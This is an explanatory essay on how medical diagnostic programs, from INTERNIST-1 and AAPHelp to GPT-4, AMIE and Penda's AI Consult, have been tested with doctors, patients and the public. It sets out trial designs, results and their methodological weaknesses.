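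In *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems*, Miller and Masarie (1990) argued that early developers had contributed to doctors' lack of interest in diagnostic programs by choosing too ambitious a model. In the "Greek Oracle" model, a doctor who cannot make a diagnosis hands the case over to the program and waits for the answer. Randolph Miller was criticizing his own work, since he had helped build INTERNIST-1.

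Miller (2010) recalled in *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis* that a full INTERNIST-1 consultation, including entering the case, took 60 to 90 minutes. The team came to realize that doctors rarely need a program to take over, because few lose all their diagnostic ability when a case is difficult.

QMR therefore let doctors choose what to ask. A doctor could enter four findings (fever, a heart murmur, a slightly enlarged spleen and anaemia) and quickly get a ranked list of 135 possibilities, with an infection of the heart valves at the top. A doctor who already suspected a disease could ask QMR to critique the idea, and it would list the findings the disease explained, the expected findings that were absent, and the findings worth checking next. *Knowledge-Based Systems in Medicine* describes this approach as much more interactive and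 under the user's control.

This change also affects how to test a program. If doctors simply accept an oracle's answer, they are as accurate as the oracle. But a list of 135 diseases is useful only if the doctor can pick out the right one, so testers need to measure how well doctors diagnose when they use the list.

### Doctors with QMR and Iliad

Friedman, Elstein, Wolf and colleagues (1999), in *Enhancement of clinicians' diagnostic reasoning by computer-based consultation*, ran such a test of QMR and Iliad at academic centres that had developed neither program. They recruited 72 faculty members, 72 senior residents and 72 final-year medical students. After some training, each participant worked through nine of the 36 cases that Feldman's team later gave to DXplain. For each case, they listed possible diagnoses unaided, then consulted one of the programs and made a new list.

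The correct disease was on 39.5% of the first lists and 45.4% of the second, a net gain of 115 cases. Participants added the correct disease after 232 consultations, or 20% of the cases where they had first missed it, and dropped it after 117, or 15% of the cases where they had first listed it. They may have dropped some correct diagnoses because a list could hold only six, so anyone with a full list had to remove one to add a new suggestion.

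The students improved most. *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs* (Kostopoulou, Rosen and colleagues, 2014) reports that the rise excluding students was from 46.4% to 50.8%. The students must therefore have gone from about a quarter of cases to about a third, still well below the qualified doctors' starting rate. QMR also helped more than Iliad, although it covered fewer diseases (623, compared with 920).

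Everyone worked unaided first, and no group reconsidered the cases without a program, so some of the improvement could have come from thinking about the cases for longer. Extra time is less likely to explain QMR's advantage over Iliad, because both groups had it.

### Doctors with GPT-4

Goh and colleagues avoided this problem by randomly choosing which doctors could use GPT-4. In late 2023, 50 doctors spent an hour on up to six unpublished cases. All could use their normal references, and half could also use GPT-4.

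| | Median score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with normal references | 74% |
| Doctors with normal references and GPT-4 | 76% |
| GPT-4 alone | 92% |

The estimated benefit of access to GPT-4 was 2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −4 to 8. That range includes a modest benefit, but not one as large as the 16 points by which GPT-4 alone outscored the doctors without access to it.

Poor prompting is one possible explanation. The researchers had refined the prompt they used for GPT-4 alone, and it included the whole case and all the questions, whereas the doctors had no training in writing prompts. If practice improves prompting, regular users should have benefited more. Doctors who used LLMs more than once a month did score 5 points higher with GPT-4, while the others scored half a point lower. But the confidence intervals were wide (−7 to 16 for the regular users), so this is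 only weak evidence that practice helps.

The scoring may also have favoured the model, since 12 of the rubric's 19 points were for evidence for and against each diagnosis. GPT-4 can write out this evidence in seconds, while a doctor with about ten minutes per case may leave some of it out. A doctor who got the right diagnosis from GPT-4 but didn't copy its evidence would have gained few points. When Goh and colleagues looked only at the final diagnosis, doctors with GPT-4 had 1.9 times the odds of being at least partly correct, but the confidence interval ran from 0.9 to 4.0, so the difference could be due to chance.

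In the later trial of management decisions, doctors with GPT-4 scored almost as well as GPT-4 alone and better than doctors without it. However, *AI Consilium* (2026) notes that the doctors with GPT-4 worked more slowly.

### Good advice rejected and bad advice accepted

A third possible explanation is that doctors saw the right answer but didn't believe it. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* measured how often this happens. 46 dermatology physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After each question, they saw an answer from a system called CORA and could change their own. CORA looks up medical sources and cites them, and it used Meta's Llama 4 Scout.

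The published counts make it possible to work out how CORA would have scored on the same 736 decisions, and how well the physicians could have done with perfect judgement about when to follow it:

| | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Physicians alone | 521 (70.8%) |
| Physicians after seeing CORA's answer | 608 (82.6%) |
| CORA alone | 644 (87.5%) |
| Physicians, if they had followed CORA only when it was right | 692 (94.0%) |

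On 171 occasions the physician was wrong and CORA was right, and physicians corrected their answer in 110 of these and left the mistake in 61. On 48 occasions the physician was right and CORA was wrong, and physicians kept their answer in 31 and gave it up in 17. They would have scored higher by copying CORA every time, and higher still by judging better when to follow its advice.

CORA's citations made physicians more willing to follow it, whether it was right or wrong. When CORA was right and the physician was wrong, physicians corrected their answer 77% of the time if they thought a citation supported CORA, and 34% if they did not. When CORA was wrong and the physician was right, physicians kept their answer in 8 of 23 cases if they thought a citation supported CORA, and in 23 of 25 if they did not.

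These last numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the citations at random. A physician who already found an answer convincing may have been quicker to decide that the citation supported it. Still, it is hard to recommend simply telling doctors to trust LLMs more, because the physicians were sometimes too sceptical and sometimes not sceptical enough.

### When the advice arrives

Doctors may also ignore advice because it comes too late. Kostopoulou and colleagues argued that doctors think of a few possible diseases within seconds, and that these first ideas determine what they ask next and how they interpret the answers. By the time a doctor consults a program, they may have settled on a diagnosis and collected mainly the facts that fit it.

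In one experiment, 297 GPs in England questioned nine simulated patients. One group saw a list of possible diagnoses, adapted from DXplain, before asking anything. A second group gave a diagnosis first and then saw a list of diseases they had not yet ruled out. A third group saw no list. The GPs diagnosed 69% of cases correctly with the early list, 65% with the late one and 63% with none.

Of the two improvements, only the one from the early list was statistically significant. This is good evidence that early suggestions help, but weaker evidence that they help more than late ones, because chance could account for the 4-point difference between the two groups.

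The early list included the correct disease in every case, so a test that scored only the list would have given it 100%. The GPs who saw the list still got the diagnosis wrong almost a third of the time. The list averaged 17 diseases in random order, and in every case a more common disease could explain some of the symptoms.

### Structured work with a model

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tried to make GPT-4 easier to work with. They gave it detailed instructions to analyse each case independently of the doctor. The model then compared the two sets of diagnoses in a table, listed the evidence for and against each, and invited the doctor to discuss them. One group of doctors saw the model's analysis before giving their own, while the other group answered first and could then revise.

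The trial used Goh's six cases and scoring system, with 70 new doctors:

| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with normal references | 75% |
| Model as second opinion | 82% |
| Model as first opinion | 85% |
| Model alone | 87% |

The 75% comes from the second-opinion group's first answers. That group's 7-point improvement has the same weakness as Friedman's result, because these doctors also had a second look at each case. The first-opinion group is better evidence because it consisted of different doctors who had the model's help from the start. They scored about 10 points higher than the second-opinion group did on its first answers.

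Everett and colleagues credited the improvement to the design of the system, since GPT-4 alone had scored about the same in Goh's trial. That is plausible, but no group in their trial used ordinary ChatGPT, and the two trials differed in other ways. Everett's team showed the doctors how to paste in the whole case, and a smaller share of the doctors were new to the technology. Six of the 70 had never used generative AI, while 8 of the 50 in Goh's trial had never used an LLM.

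The second-opinion group improved their final diagnoses and next steps, so these doctors did more than copy out the model's evidence. Those decisions were worth 4 of the 19 points, and the group gained about 0.6 points on them, nearly half of its total gain of 1.3. Scores for the decisions rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. Doctors who saw the model's analysis first did better still, although the two groups' overall scores were not significantly different.

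When doctors asked the model for a second opinion, their answers seem to have influenced it despite instructions to disregard them. Everett and colleagues checked 29 cases from each group. The model's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it had received the doctor's answers first, compared with 3% when it had not. A doctor could easily mistake this overlap for independent confirmation. Software could prevent the influence by withholding the doctor's answers until the model has finished its analysis.

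### What the average hides

Several meta-analyses published in 2026, including Wang, Zhang and colleagues' *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, pooled the results of many studies comparing clinicians with and without LLMs. According to *AI Consilium*, these reviews found that clinicians with LLMs did better on average on several measures of diagnosis, but the size of the benefit varied with the model, the cases and the study design. Many of the studies had a substantial risk of bias, and the average may be too high because studies that find a benefit are more likely to be published.

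*Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomized trial with 68 students. Those with an LLM ranked the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. The gap was wider for a case of granulomatosis with polyangiitis, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, where the figures were 85.3% and 0%.

The result in radiology was much weaker. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* found that physicians did 5.0 points better with an LLM's standard answer and 2.5 points better with its list of possible diagnoses, but either difference could be due to chance.

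QMR and Iliad helped students most, but in *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, experienced doctors gained almost as much from an LLM as their juniors did. After seeing suggestions from Claude Sonnet 4.5, senior orthopaedic physicians improved from 59% to 83% and mid-level ones from 42% to 69%. The senior physicians may have gained so much because even a specialist can know little about a very rare disease. Part of both groups' gains may also have come from seeing the same 40 cases twice.

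### Members of the public with a chatbot

People without medical training have to decide which symptoms to mention and which advice to believe. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 1,298 adults in the UK did this in 2024.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the right level of care for each, from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions each scenario could suggest. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. Most people in the control group used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the NHS's.

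| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model named one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone chose the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

In all three LLM groups, fewer than 34.5% of participants' own answers named a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high. The LLMs made no clear difference to the level of care people chose. No LLM group chose the right level more than 44.2% of the time, and people with and without an LLM tended to choose care that was not urgent enough.

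Useful information was lost at two points in these conversations. The first was when participants described their case to the model. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the participant mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. Some participants also asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the model could usefully say.

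The second loss was between the model's reply and the participant's answer. The models named a relevant condition in about two-thirds of conversations, but participants included one in only about a third of their answers. On average, a model suggested 2.2 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.3 conditions, of which 39% were relevant, so they did only slightly better than if they had picked from the model's suggestions at random.

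Some of the bad advice resulted from the models' own errors. Two participants described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. One got advice from the model to seek emergency care, and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

The fall from about 95% to under 34.5% probably exaggerates how much accuracy was lost in the conversations. An answer counted as correct if it named any relevant condition, so a model that listed several had more chances than a participant who listed one. The level of care is a fairer comparison because each scenario had only one right answer. The models alone averaged 56.3% on this, and the gap between them and the best group using them was much smaller, at about 12 points. Even if participants had always followed the models' advice, many would still have chosen the wrong level of care.

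The participants were also reading about symptoms they did not have. Someone who is really ill could answer a question the scenario did not cover, but might be too frightened or unwell to explain things clearly. Newer models give better medical answers than these three, but Bean and colleagues said it was unclear whether such improvements would help the people using them.

### Simulated patients

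Testing every new model on more than a thousand people would be slow, so developers often use a second LLM to play the patient. Bean and colleagues checked whether this works by repeating their experiment with GPT-4o in place of the participants. The simulated patients did much better than real people, naming a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and choosing the right level of care 57.3% of the time.

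The simulated patients were also much more alike than real people. The researchers ran each of the 30 combinations of scenario and model ten times. In 26 of them, the simulated patients chose the right level of care either all ten times or never. Their results only weakly predicted which scenarios real people would find hard to assess for level of care, and did not predict which they would find hard when naming conditions.

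This limits what testers could learn from the experiment Fraile Navarro's team wants, in which a model gets scripted replies to its questions. It could show whether the model asks about the right symptoms, but not whether a worried person would answer fully or act on the advice. Bean and colleagues used one model and one short prompt for all their simulated patients, so a more realistic simulation might do better. Testers would still have to check its results against those of real people.

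### Blaming the user

The anthropologist Diana Forsythe spent years observing the people who built expert systems. In her 1992 essay "Blaming the User in Medical Informatics", she argued that when doctors did not use a program, its builders tended to blame the doctors instead of asking whether the program suited their work.

Her criticism did not apply to every builder. Two years earlier, Miller and Masarie had blamed their own model of consultation. The MYCIN team had also accepted that the program might be at fault when doctors refused sound advice.

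It applies to some of today's explanations, but not all. Goh and colleagues suggested training doctors to write better prompts, which treats the doctors' lack of skill as the problem. But they also suggested that hospitals could build ready-made prompts into their software, and Everett's team, which included several of the same researchers, later redesigned the system.

Bean and colleagues wrote that users "often failed to provide the models with sufficient information". If a patient mentioned only a headache, a GP would not usually call that the patient's failure, because finding out the rest is the GP's job. The researchers made much the same point and concluded that medical chatbots will need to learn to interview people as doctors do.

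The experiments give some support to Forsythe's view that builders should look first at the program. Without being taught to think differently, GPs did better when researchers showed them a list before they started asking questions. Everett's doctors also improved with the redesigned system after only a short demonstration. But a better design may not be enough, since the dermatology physicians passed up 61 chances to correct a mistake when CORA had shown them the right answer. A trial could compare training with redesign by teaching one group of doctors to use an ordinary chatbot and giving another group a redesigned system without training.

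## Trials in working clinics

Doctors who diagnose written cases better with a program's help may not treat their own patients better. They may be too busy to open the program, or may already do well enough on the illnesses they usually see. To find out whether the program helps patients, researchers have to put it into a hospital or clinic and follow the patients.

Few of the older systems were tried in working clinics. Reiter points out in *We can learn from the past in AI/Medicine* that nobody used MYCIN clinically despite its test results. DXplain was used on hospital wards, and a hospital study found shorter stays for patients with complex conditions. Shorter stays suggest a saving, but they don't show that patients were any healthier. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, built decision trees for some common conditions into its record system in 2019. Within a year its staff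 were following national guidelines more than 90% of the time, against a national baseline of 40%, but Penda was running other quality programmes at the same time.

AAPHelp, the Leeds program for abdominal pain, has by far the richest record of trials in working clinics. Yet even for abdominal pain, most researchers tested the tools alone. In *Systematic reviews of clinical decision tools for acute abdominal pain*, Liu, Wyatt and colleagues found 32 studies of the tools' accuracy but only two of hospital doctors' accuracy when using them.

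### AAPHelp in eight hospitals

In the Leeds group's first report, in 1972, the program diagnosed 91.8% of patients correctly, compared with 79.6% for the most senior doctor who saw each patient. In *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain*, Adams, Chan and colleagues (1986) tested whether junior doctors in eight British hospitals would do better with the program. More than 250 doctors took part, and the team followed 16,737 patients until they left hospital or died.

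The doctor recorded the patient's symptoms and signs on a structured paper form, and the doctor or a research assistant typed them into a small computer. The program compared the patient with 6,000 earlier ones from 13 countries and gave a probability for each possible disease. The team compared 4,075 patients from before the system arrived with 12,662 from afterwards:

| | Before | With the system |
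|---|---|---|
| First doctor's diagnosis correct | 45.6% | 65.3% |
| Diagnosis correct after tests and consultation | 57.9% | 74.2% |
| Patients with appendicitis whose appendix had burst before surgery | 23.7% | 11.5% |
| Operations that found nothing needing emergency surgery, per year | 313 | 174 |
| Decisions that delayed necessary surgery by a day or otherwise endangered life | 0.9% | 0.2% |
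| Deaths | 1.20% | 0.92% |

The figures for burst appendices and unnecessary operations are the most persuasive. Surgeons can reduce either one by operating more or less readily, but the other will usually rise. Both fell by about half, which suggests that doctors got better at telling who needed surgery.

The fall in deaths could easily be due to chance (p = 0.34). Adams and colleagues said so in the paper, but their abstract reports a 22% fall in "observed mortality" without that caveat.

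Part of the rise in accuracy came from doctors recording a diagnosis more often. The team counted a missing diagnosis as an error, and the share of patients for whom the first doctor wrote none fell from 14% to 2%. Among patients who got a diagnosis, accuracy rose from about 53% to 67%, so the doctors were also choosing diagnoses better.

### Separating the form from the computer

Doctors at hospitals that installed AAPHelp also had a new form to fill in, and some received regular feedback on how often they had been right. Adams and colleagues divided 112 doctors in four of the hospitals into four groups to find out which of these changes had an effect. One group used only the forms, one used the forms and the computer, one used the forms and received feedback, and one had all three.

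| What the doctors had | First diagnosis correct |
|---|---|
| Neither forms nor computer (earlier period) | 45.7% |
| Forms | 56.7% |
| Forms and computer | 64.8% |
| Forms, computer and feedback | 68% or more in every hospital |

The gain from the first row to the last was about 22 percentage points, and the team might have credited the program with all of it if they had compared only those two rows. Half of the gain came with a paper form, which reminded inexperienced doctors to ask about everything that mattered, whether or not a computer processed the answers. The computer added about eight points to the gain from the form.

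*Déjà vu in healthcare AI* (Wong, Evans and colleagues, 2026) reports that feedback without the computer also worked well, bringing accuracy close to that of the full system. A hospital that already told its doctors how their cases had turned out might therefore have gained little from buying the computer.

Wong and colleagues wrote that the Leeds group thought changes in how doctors worked mattered more than the computer's advice. But in the 1986 regression analysis, forms and computers contributed about equally. The two accounts are compatible if the changes in how doctors worked include feedback as well as forms.

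Wong and colleagues also described the study as one of the first randomized trials of computer decision support, but the original paper does not support this. Four hospitals made only a before-and-after comparison. For the other four, Adams and colleagues did not explain how they assigned doctors to groups, so one group could have had more motivated or more skilled doctors. The design was still better than most because it had a group for each explanation the team wanted to test.

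A later study, *Can computer aided teaching packages improve clinical care* (de Dombal, Dallos and McAdam, 1991), tested whether the advice had to arrive during the consultation, using 12,506 patients at two hospitals. Doctors who used the forms and got live advice did better than doctors who used the forms alone. But doctors who used the forms and a computer teaching package did at least as well as those with live advice. Some of AAPHelp's benefit may therefore have come from what doctors learned by using it.

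Surgical journals published harsher assessments. Sutton's (1989) review of the field, *Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, criticized the trials for poor design, bias and selective reporting. He accepted that patients did better in hospitals that introduced the system, but thought future work should focus on the forms and the feedback, without the computer.

### Other cities and later years

AAPHelp was much less accurate when doctors in Copenhagen tried it on their patients. A program that applies Bayes' rule depends on how common each disease and finding is, which varies from place to place. In the earlier invented example, 30 of every 100 patients had appendicitis, and a patient with tenderness low on the right side had a 63% chance of it. If only 15 of every 100 patients in a new city have appendicitis, that chance is 41%, but a program with the old numbers will still give 63%. Doctors in another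 city may also mean something different by "tenderness".

The Leeds group responded by collecting cases from more countries. Wong and colleagues report that accuracy differed much less between sites in later international studies, which included more than 15,000 patients.

The program still did poorly in Scotland. Sutton (1989), in *How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?*, tested it on 6,962 cases at three hospitals and found it right in 48% to 59% of them. An amended version was right in 56% to 62%, while the doctors were right in 65% at each hospital. He concluded that programs based on Bayes' rule had no useful role in diagnosing abdominal pain. His figures don't establish this, because a program that is less accurate than a doctor can still draw attention to a disease the doctor has missed. In the eight-hospital trial, the program was right in 68% of the cases where doctors used it.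 That was only slightly more often than the doctors' own first diagnoses, but adding the program to the forms still helped.

Researchers at another Scottish centre followed the program for 15 years. At first it outperformed all the clinicians, with 78% of its diagnoses correct. By the end its accuracy had fallen to 55%, below the average for resident doctors, whose accuracy had stayed the same.

Wong and colleagues treat this as an early example of data drift, in which a program gets worse because the patients, or the way doctors record them, have changed. But Susan Clamp, a co-author who had worked on AAPHelp, recalled an unpublished finding that suggests a different explanation. Doctors had gradually stopped using the program for obvious cases, so it was being judged only on the hard ones.

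In the 1986 trial, some doctors skipped the computer because they thought the diagnosis was obvious, and adding those cases back raised the program's accuracy from 68% to just over 70%. The Scottish fall, from 78% to 55%, was far bigger. Even if the program would have got every obvious case right, doctors would have had to stop entering about half of their patients to produce a fall that large. If researchers scored the residents on the same shrinking set of hard cases, the residents' accuracy would probably have fallen too, but it held steady. Skipped cases probably explain some of the decline, and a record of the patients doctors did not enter would have shown how much.

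Many hospitals stopped using the program. After the 1986 trial, 94% of the users who answered a survey wanted it to be more widely available, although 30% said it took too long when they were busy. In 1987 seven health districts in north-west England tried it. Within 12 months only two were still using it routinely, according to *Computer aided diagnosis of abdominal pain* (Clyma and Lancaster, 1993).

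### AMIE in a Boston clinic

Google's AMIE has moved from published cases to real patients. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2025 study at a primary care practice of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, the hospital where o1 had given its second opinions. Patients with an urgent appointment typed answers to AMIE's questions up to five days before the visit. AMIE then suggested diagnoses for them to discuss with their doctor, who received the transcript and a summary.

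A physician watched each conversation live on a shared screen, with instructions to stop it if the patient seemed to be in danger or distress, if the conversation could lead to harm, or if the patient asked. The physicians stopped none of the 100 completed conversations, but they spoke to the patient about a problem three times: once to rule out a possible emergency, once to explain when to seek emergency care, and once because AMIE had described a past operation as upcoming. Afterwards, they went over each conversation with the patient and corrected any errors.

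The result is encouraging for a first trial, but it is weak evidence of how AMIE would perform without a supervisor. Zero stops in 100 conversations is also compatible with a true rate of about 3 in 100, which would be a serious problem in a busy clinic.

The patients were also easier than average. Clinic staff had already decided that none of them needed emergency care. The team excluded pregnant patients, patients with mental health complaints, people whose main language was not English, and anyone without a computer or similar device, since AMIE did not run on phones. About half of the participants were under 50, although people over 60 made more than half of the clinic's urgent visits during the study.

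Eight weeks after the visit, three internists read each patient's record and agreed on a final diagnosis. AMIE's list of up to seven possible diagnoses had included it for 88 of the 98 patients who kept their appointments (90%). It was among the first three for 73 patients and first for 55 (56%). No doctor made a list from the same conversations, so these figures can't be compared with a doctor's.

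They may also be slightly too high. No test ever confirmed the diagnosis for 52 of the patients, so the internists had to rely on what the doctors had written. Those doctors had been sent AMIE's list before the appointment. If AMIE suggested a pulled muscle and the doctor agreed, the doctor would record that diagnosis and AMIE would be scored as correct, even if the patient had something else. But in 16 of the 60 surveys they returned, doctors said they had not had a chance to read the material, so it could not have influenced all of them.

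The same problem affects the comparison between AMIE and the doctors. Internists rated both sets of diagnoses and treatment plans without knowing which were AMIE's. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in how safe and appropriate the plans were, but they thought the doctors' plans were more practical and better value for money. Unlike AMIE, the doctors could examine the patient, and they also had AMIE's notes, though not its plan. A doctor may have done well partly because of AMIE, so the ratings don't measure how the two would compare if they worked separately.

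Withholding AMIE's notes from a randomly chosen half of the doctors would have fixed this and given the study a control group, which it needed to show whether the conversations improved anyone's care. Brodeur and colleagues presented the work as a feasibility study and did not aim to include a control group. Halfway through, after 50 conversations, AMIE had become too slow, so they had to replace Gemini 2.5 Pro with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash. The results therefore come from a mixture of two systems.

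### Better notes in Nairobi

Penda Health replaced its decision trees with a language model. At its clinics, clinical officers with three years of training and a one-year internship see most patients on their own. The tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to read the record as the officer fills it in. It shows a green tick if it finds no problem, a yellow bell if it has a suggestion, and a red pop-up for anything serious, such as an unnecessary antibiotic. The officer has to acknowledge a red alert but can ignore the advice.

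In early 2025 Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the officers at each of 15 clinics. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, who came mainly from Penda and OpenAI, compared almost 40,000 visits in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025). A panel of 108 physicians read the notes from 5,666 of the visits, without knowing which officers had the tool, and marked any serious errors. GPT-4.1 marked the notes as well.

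| Type of error | Reduction according to physicians | Reduction according to GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 31.8% | 46.5% |
| Choice of tests | 10.3% | 9.9% |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% | 19.4% |
| Treatment | 12.7% | 21.5% |

These are relative reductions. The published figures imply that the share of visits with a diagnostic error fell from about 35% to 29%, and the share with a treatment error from about 57% to 49%.

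GPT-4.1's assessments showed a much larger improvement in treatment than the physicians' did, although they matched individual physicians' assessments at least as often as those matched each other. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o come from the same company, and their outputs may reflect similar standards of good treatment, in which case GPT-4.1 would assess treatment more favorably when officers took GPT-4o's advice.

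The physicians had a different limitation, because they saw only the notes. An officer who asks about allergies but does not write down the answer appears to have made an error. If AI Consult prompts her to write it down, the error disappears from the record even though the patient gets the same care. The biggest improvement was in history-taking, where this is most likely to happen. Better note-taking is a less convincing explanation for the drop in wrong medications, since patients usually receive the prescription in the record.

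Officers with the tool also got help that the others did not. During the first month they often ignored the red alerts, and treatment errors fell by only 4.3%, which could have been chance. Penda then sent in colleagues to coach them, told each officer how they ranked against the rest, and praised those who responded well to alerts. The 12.7% reduction comes from the following seven weeks.

Korom and colleagues regard this support as essential to the tool's success, and they may be right. But their study compared officers who had both a computer and feedback with officers who had neither, and the 1986 trial had shown how much feedback can do alone. A third group, with coaching and rankings based on their notes but no alerts, would have separated the effect of the alerts from the effect of the feedback. Penda could have set this up easily, because it was already running AI Consult silently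 on the other officers' visits and recording the alerts they would have seen.

Patients in the two groups reported similar outcomes. When Penda called eight days later, 3.8% of those whose officer had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other patients. The difference was not statistically significant, and Penda had answers from fewer than four in ten patients.

### A randomized trial with patients' outcomes

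*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a second trial of the same tool, which measured what happened to patients. The trial randomized 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Researchers telephoned the patients after 3 and 14 days. A panel of six Kenyan family physicians, who did not know which officers had AI Consult, then decided whether treatment had failed. Failure included coming back with the same symptoms, needing emergency care, and being harmed by a missed diagnosis or a wrong prescription.

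Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officer had AI Consult and for 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officer did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, however, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult. The 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so chance could account for the difference.

The reversal arises because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one without it, while at Pipeline the numbers were 90 and 585. Suppose treatment fails for 4% of one clinic's patients without the tool and 3% with it, and for 1% and 0.75% at another clinic. If three-quarters of the patients with the tool attend the first clinic and three-quarters of those without it attend the second, the overall failure rate is 2.4% with the tool and 1.75%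 without it, even though the tool lowers the rate at both clinics.

Agweyu and colleagues concluded that AI Consult did not reduce treatment failure and that any benefit is probably modest. The second conclusion is safer, because they planned the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, from 2% to 1%, which few changes to a clinic's routine could achieve. Their best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. They calculated that detecting modest differences in rare events such as deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients.

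The trial may also have understated the benefit. It began in the same network four days after the previous study ended. In that study, officers with the tool had learned to avoid mistakes before any alert appeared, and the share of their visits that started with a red alert fell from 45% to 35%. Any of them who later joined the control group would have kept those habits.

Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial and judged 92% of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The experts thought the officer's decision was justified only 28% of the time. The researchers had added no incentives to use the tool this time.

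As in the first study, the notes improved. In a sample of 2,000 visits, officers with AI Consult had 1.7 times the odds of a better rating for both the diagnosis and the treatment plan. But the trial found no clear change in whether they prescribed antibiotics correctly or in how they treated high blood pressure. Some of those comparisons involved few patients, but the pattern supports the suspicion that AI Consult improves officers' notes more than the care they give. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents a patient, more than the four cents that the model cost to run.

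Two weeks may be too short to see some of the benefits. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports that Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought a four-month-old boy had a cold. A yellow alert prompted her to check his heart because it was beating fast. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. If she had sent him home, he might well have got over his cold within 14 days and been counted as a success.

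### Checking a tool after its introduction

An earlier version of AI Consult ran only when the officer clicked a button, and officers used it in about 60% of visits. Penda made the current version run on every visit so that officers would not miss warnings. This also means that if the tool starts to do worse, the cause can't be that officers stopped consulting it about easy patients. That possibility makes AAPHelp's decline in Scotland hard to interpret.

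Penda's managers pay particular attention to the share of visits that end with a red alert still in place. That share fell from 35–40% to 20% among officers with the tool, and stayed at about 40% among officers whose alerts were hidden. Physicians found diagnostic errors in 46% of the visits that ended with a red alert about the diagnosis and in 21% of those that ended with a green tick, so the colour helped to predict diagnostic errors. It did not help to predict errors in the choice of tests, where visits that ended in red and in green had almost the same error rate.

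This number measures how much officers and the model agree. It would also fall if officers learned to write whatever turns the alert green, or if Penda switched to a model that raised fewer alerts. The second is a practical concern, because Penda built AI Consult to let it swap models at any time and GPT-4o is already old. Running a new model alongside the old one for a few weeks, without showing officers its alerts, would show how often the two differ, but someone would still have to find out which was right.

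Penda needs to know what was actually wrong with its patients. AAPHelp's testers followed every patient to discharge and compared the first doctor's diagnosis with the final one. Doing this is much harder in primary care, where most people get better and never learn exactly what they had. Penda also reviews any case in which staff report harm or a near miss, and during the first study it found none in which the tool's advice had caused harm. But staff can only report problems they notice, and a missed heart defect can go unnoticed for months.

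## Who did the testing and what was shown before release

Few developers of medical programs have gathered evidence as strong as Penda's randomized trials before release. The MYCIN team had worked out what a developer should learn and in what order, and their scheme is useful for comparing what other developers have done.

### Nine steps to release

*The Problem of Evaluation* divides the development of an expert system into nine steps, based on a 1975 discussion by Shortliffe and Davis:

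| Step | What the developers do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Design the program and set long-range goals |
| 2 | Build a prototype that can handle a few cases |
| 3 | Run informal test cases and refine the program |
| 4 | Formally test its advice |
| 5 | Formally test whether its intended users accept it |
| 6 | Run it for a long period in one working setting |
| 7 | Study how useful it is to a large group of new users |
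| 8 | Adapt it for wide distribution |
| 9 | Release it, with firm plans for maintenance |

The team wanted developers to state at step 1 how they would measure success, which makes it harder to pick a flattering measure later. A program that did badly at step 4 would go back to step 3. At step 6, developers would look for problems that appear only when many people use the program outside the developers' direct control.

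The team said many systems never got past step 3. Their main examples at step 4 were MYCIN and PROSPECTOR, a program that gave advice on finding mineral deposits.

Distribution came near the end partly because it was hard. Miller recalled that to run INTERNIST-1, a doctor needed an account on a computer facility at Stanford, and getting one required federal grant support. A chatbot's developer can start with a product that people already use. OpenAI estimated in *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) that more than 230 million people a week were already asking ChatGPT about health and wellness.

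### How far each system got

The steps do not fit every product neatly, so some of these placements are approximate:

| System | Furthest step | Published tests |
|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 4 | Three trials of its advice |
| INTERNIST-1 | 4, then back to 3 | 19 published hospital cases |
| QMR | 9, around 1990 | Mostly after it went on sale |
| DXplain | 9 | Written cases, and a study in a hospital |
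| Symptom checkers in the 2015 audit | 9 | An outside test on vignettes, after release |
| AMIE | 5 | Published cases, then 100 supervised conversations in a clinic |
| ChatGPT Health | 6 in January 2026, 9 in July | HealthBench for OpenAI's models, then an outside test on vignettes |

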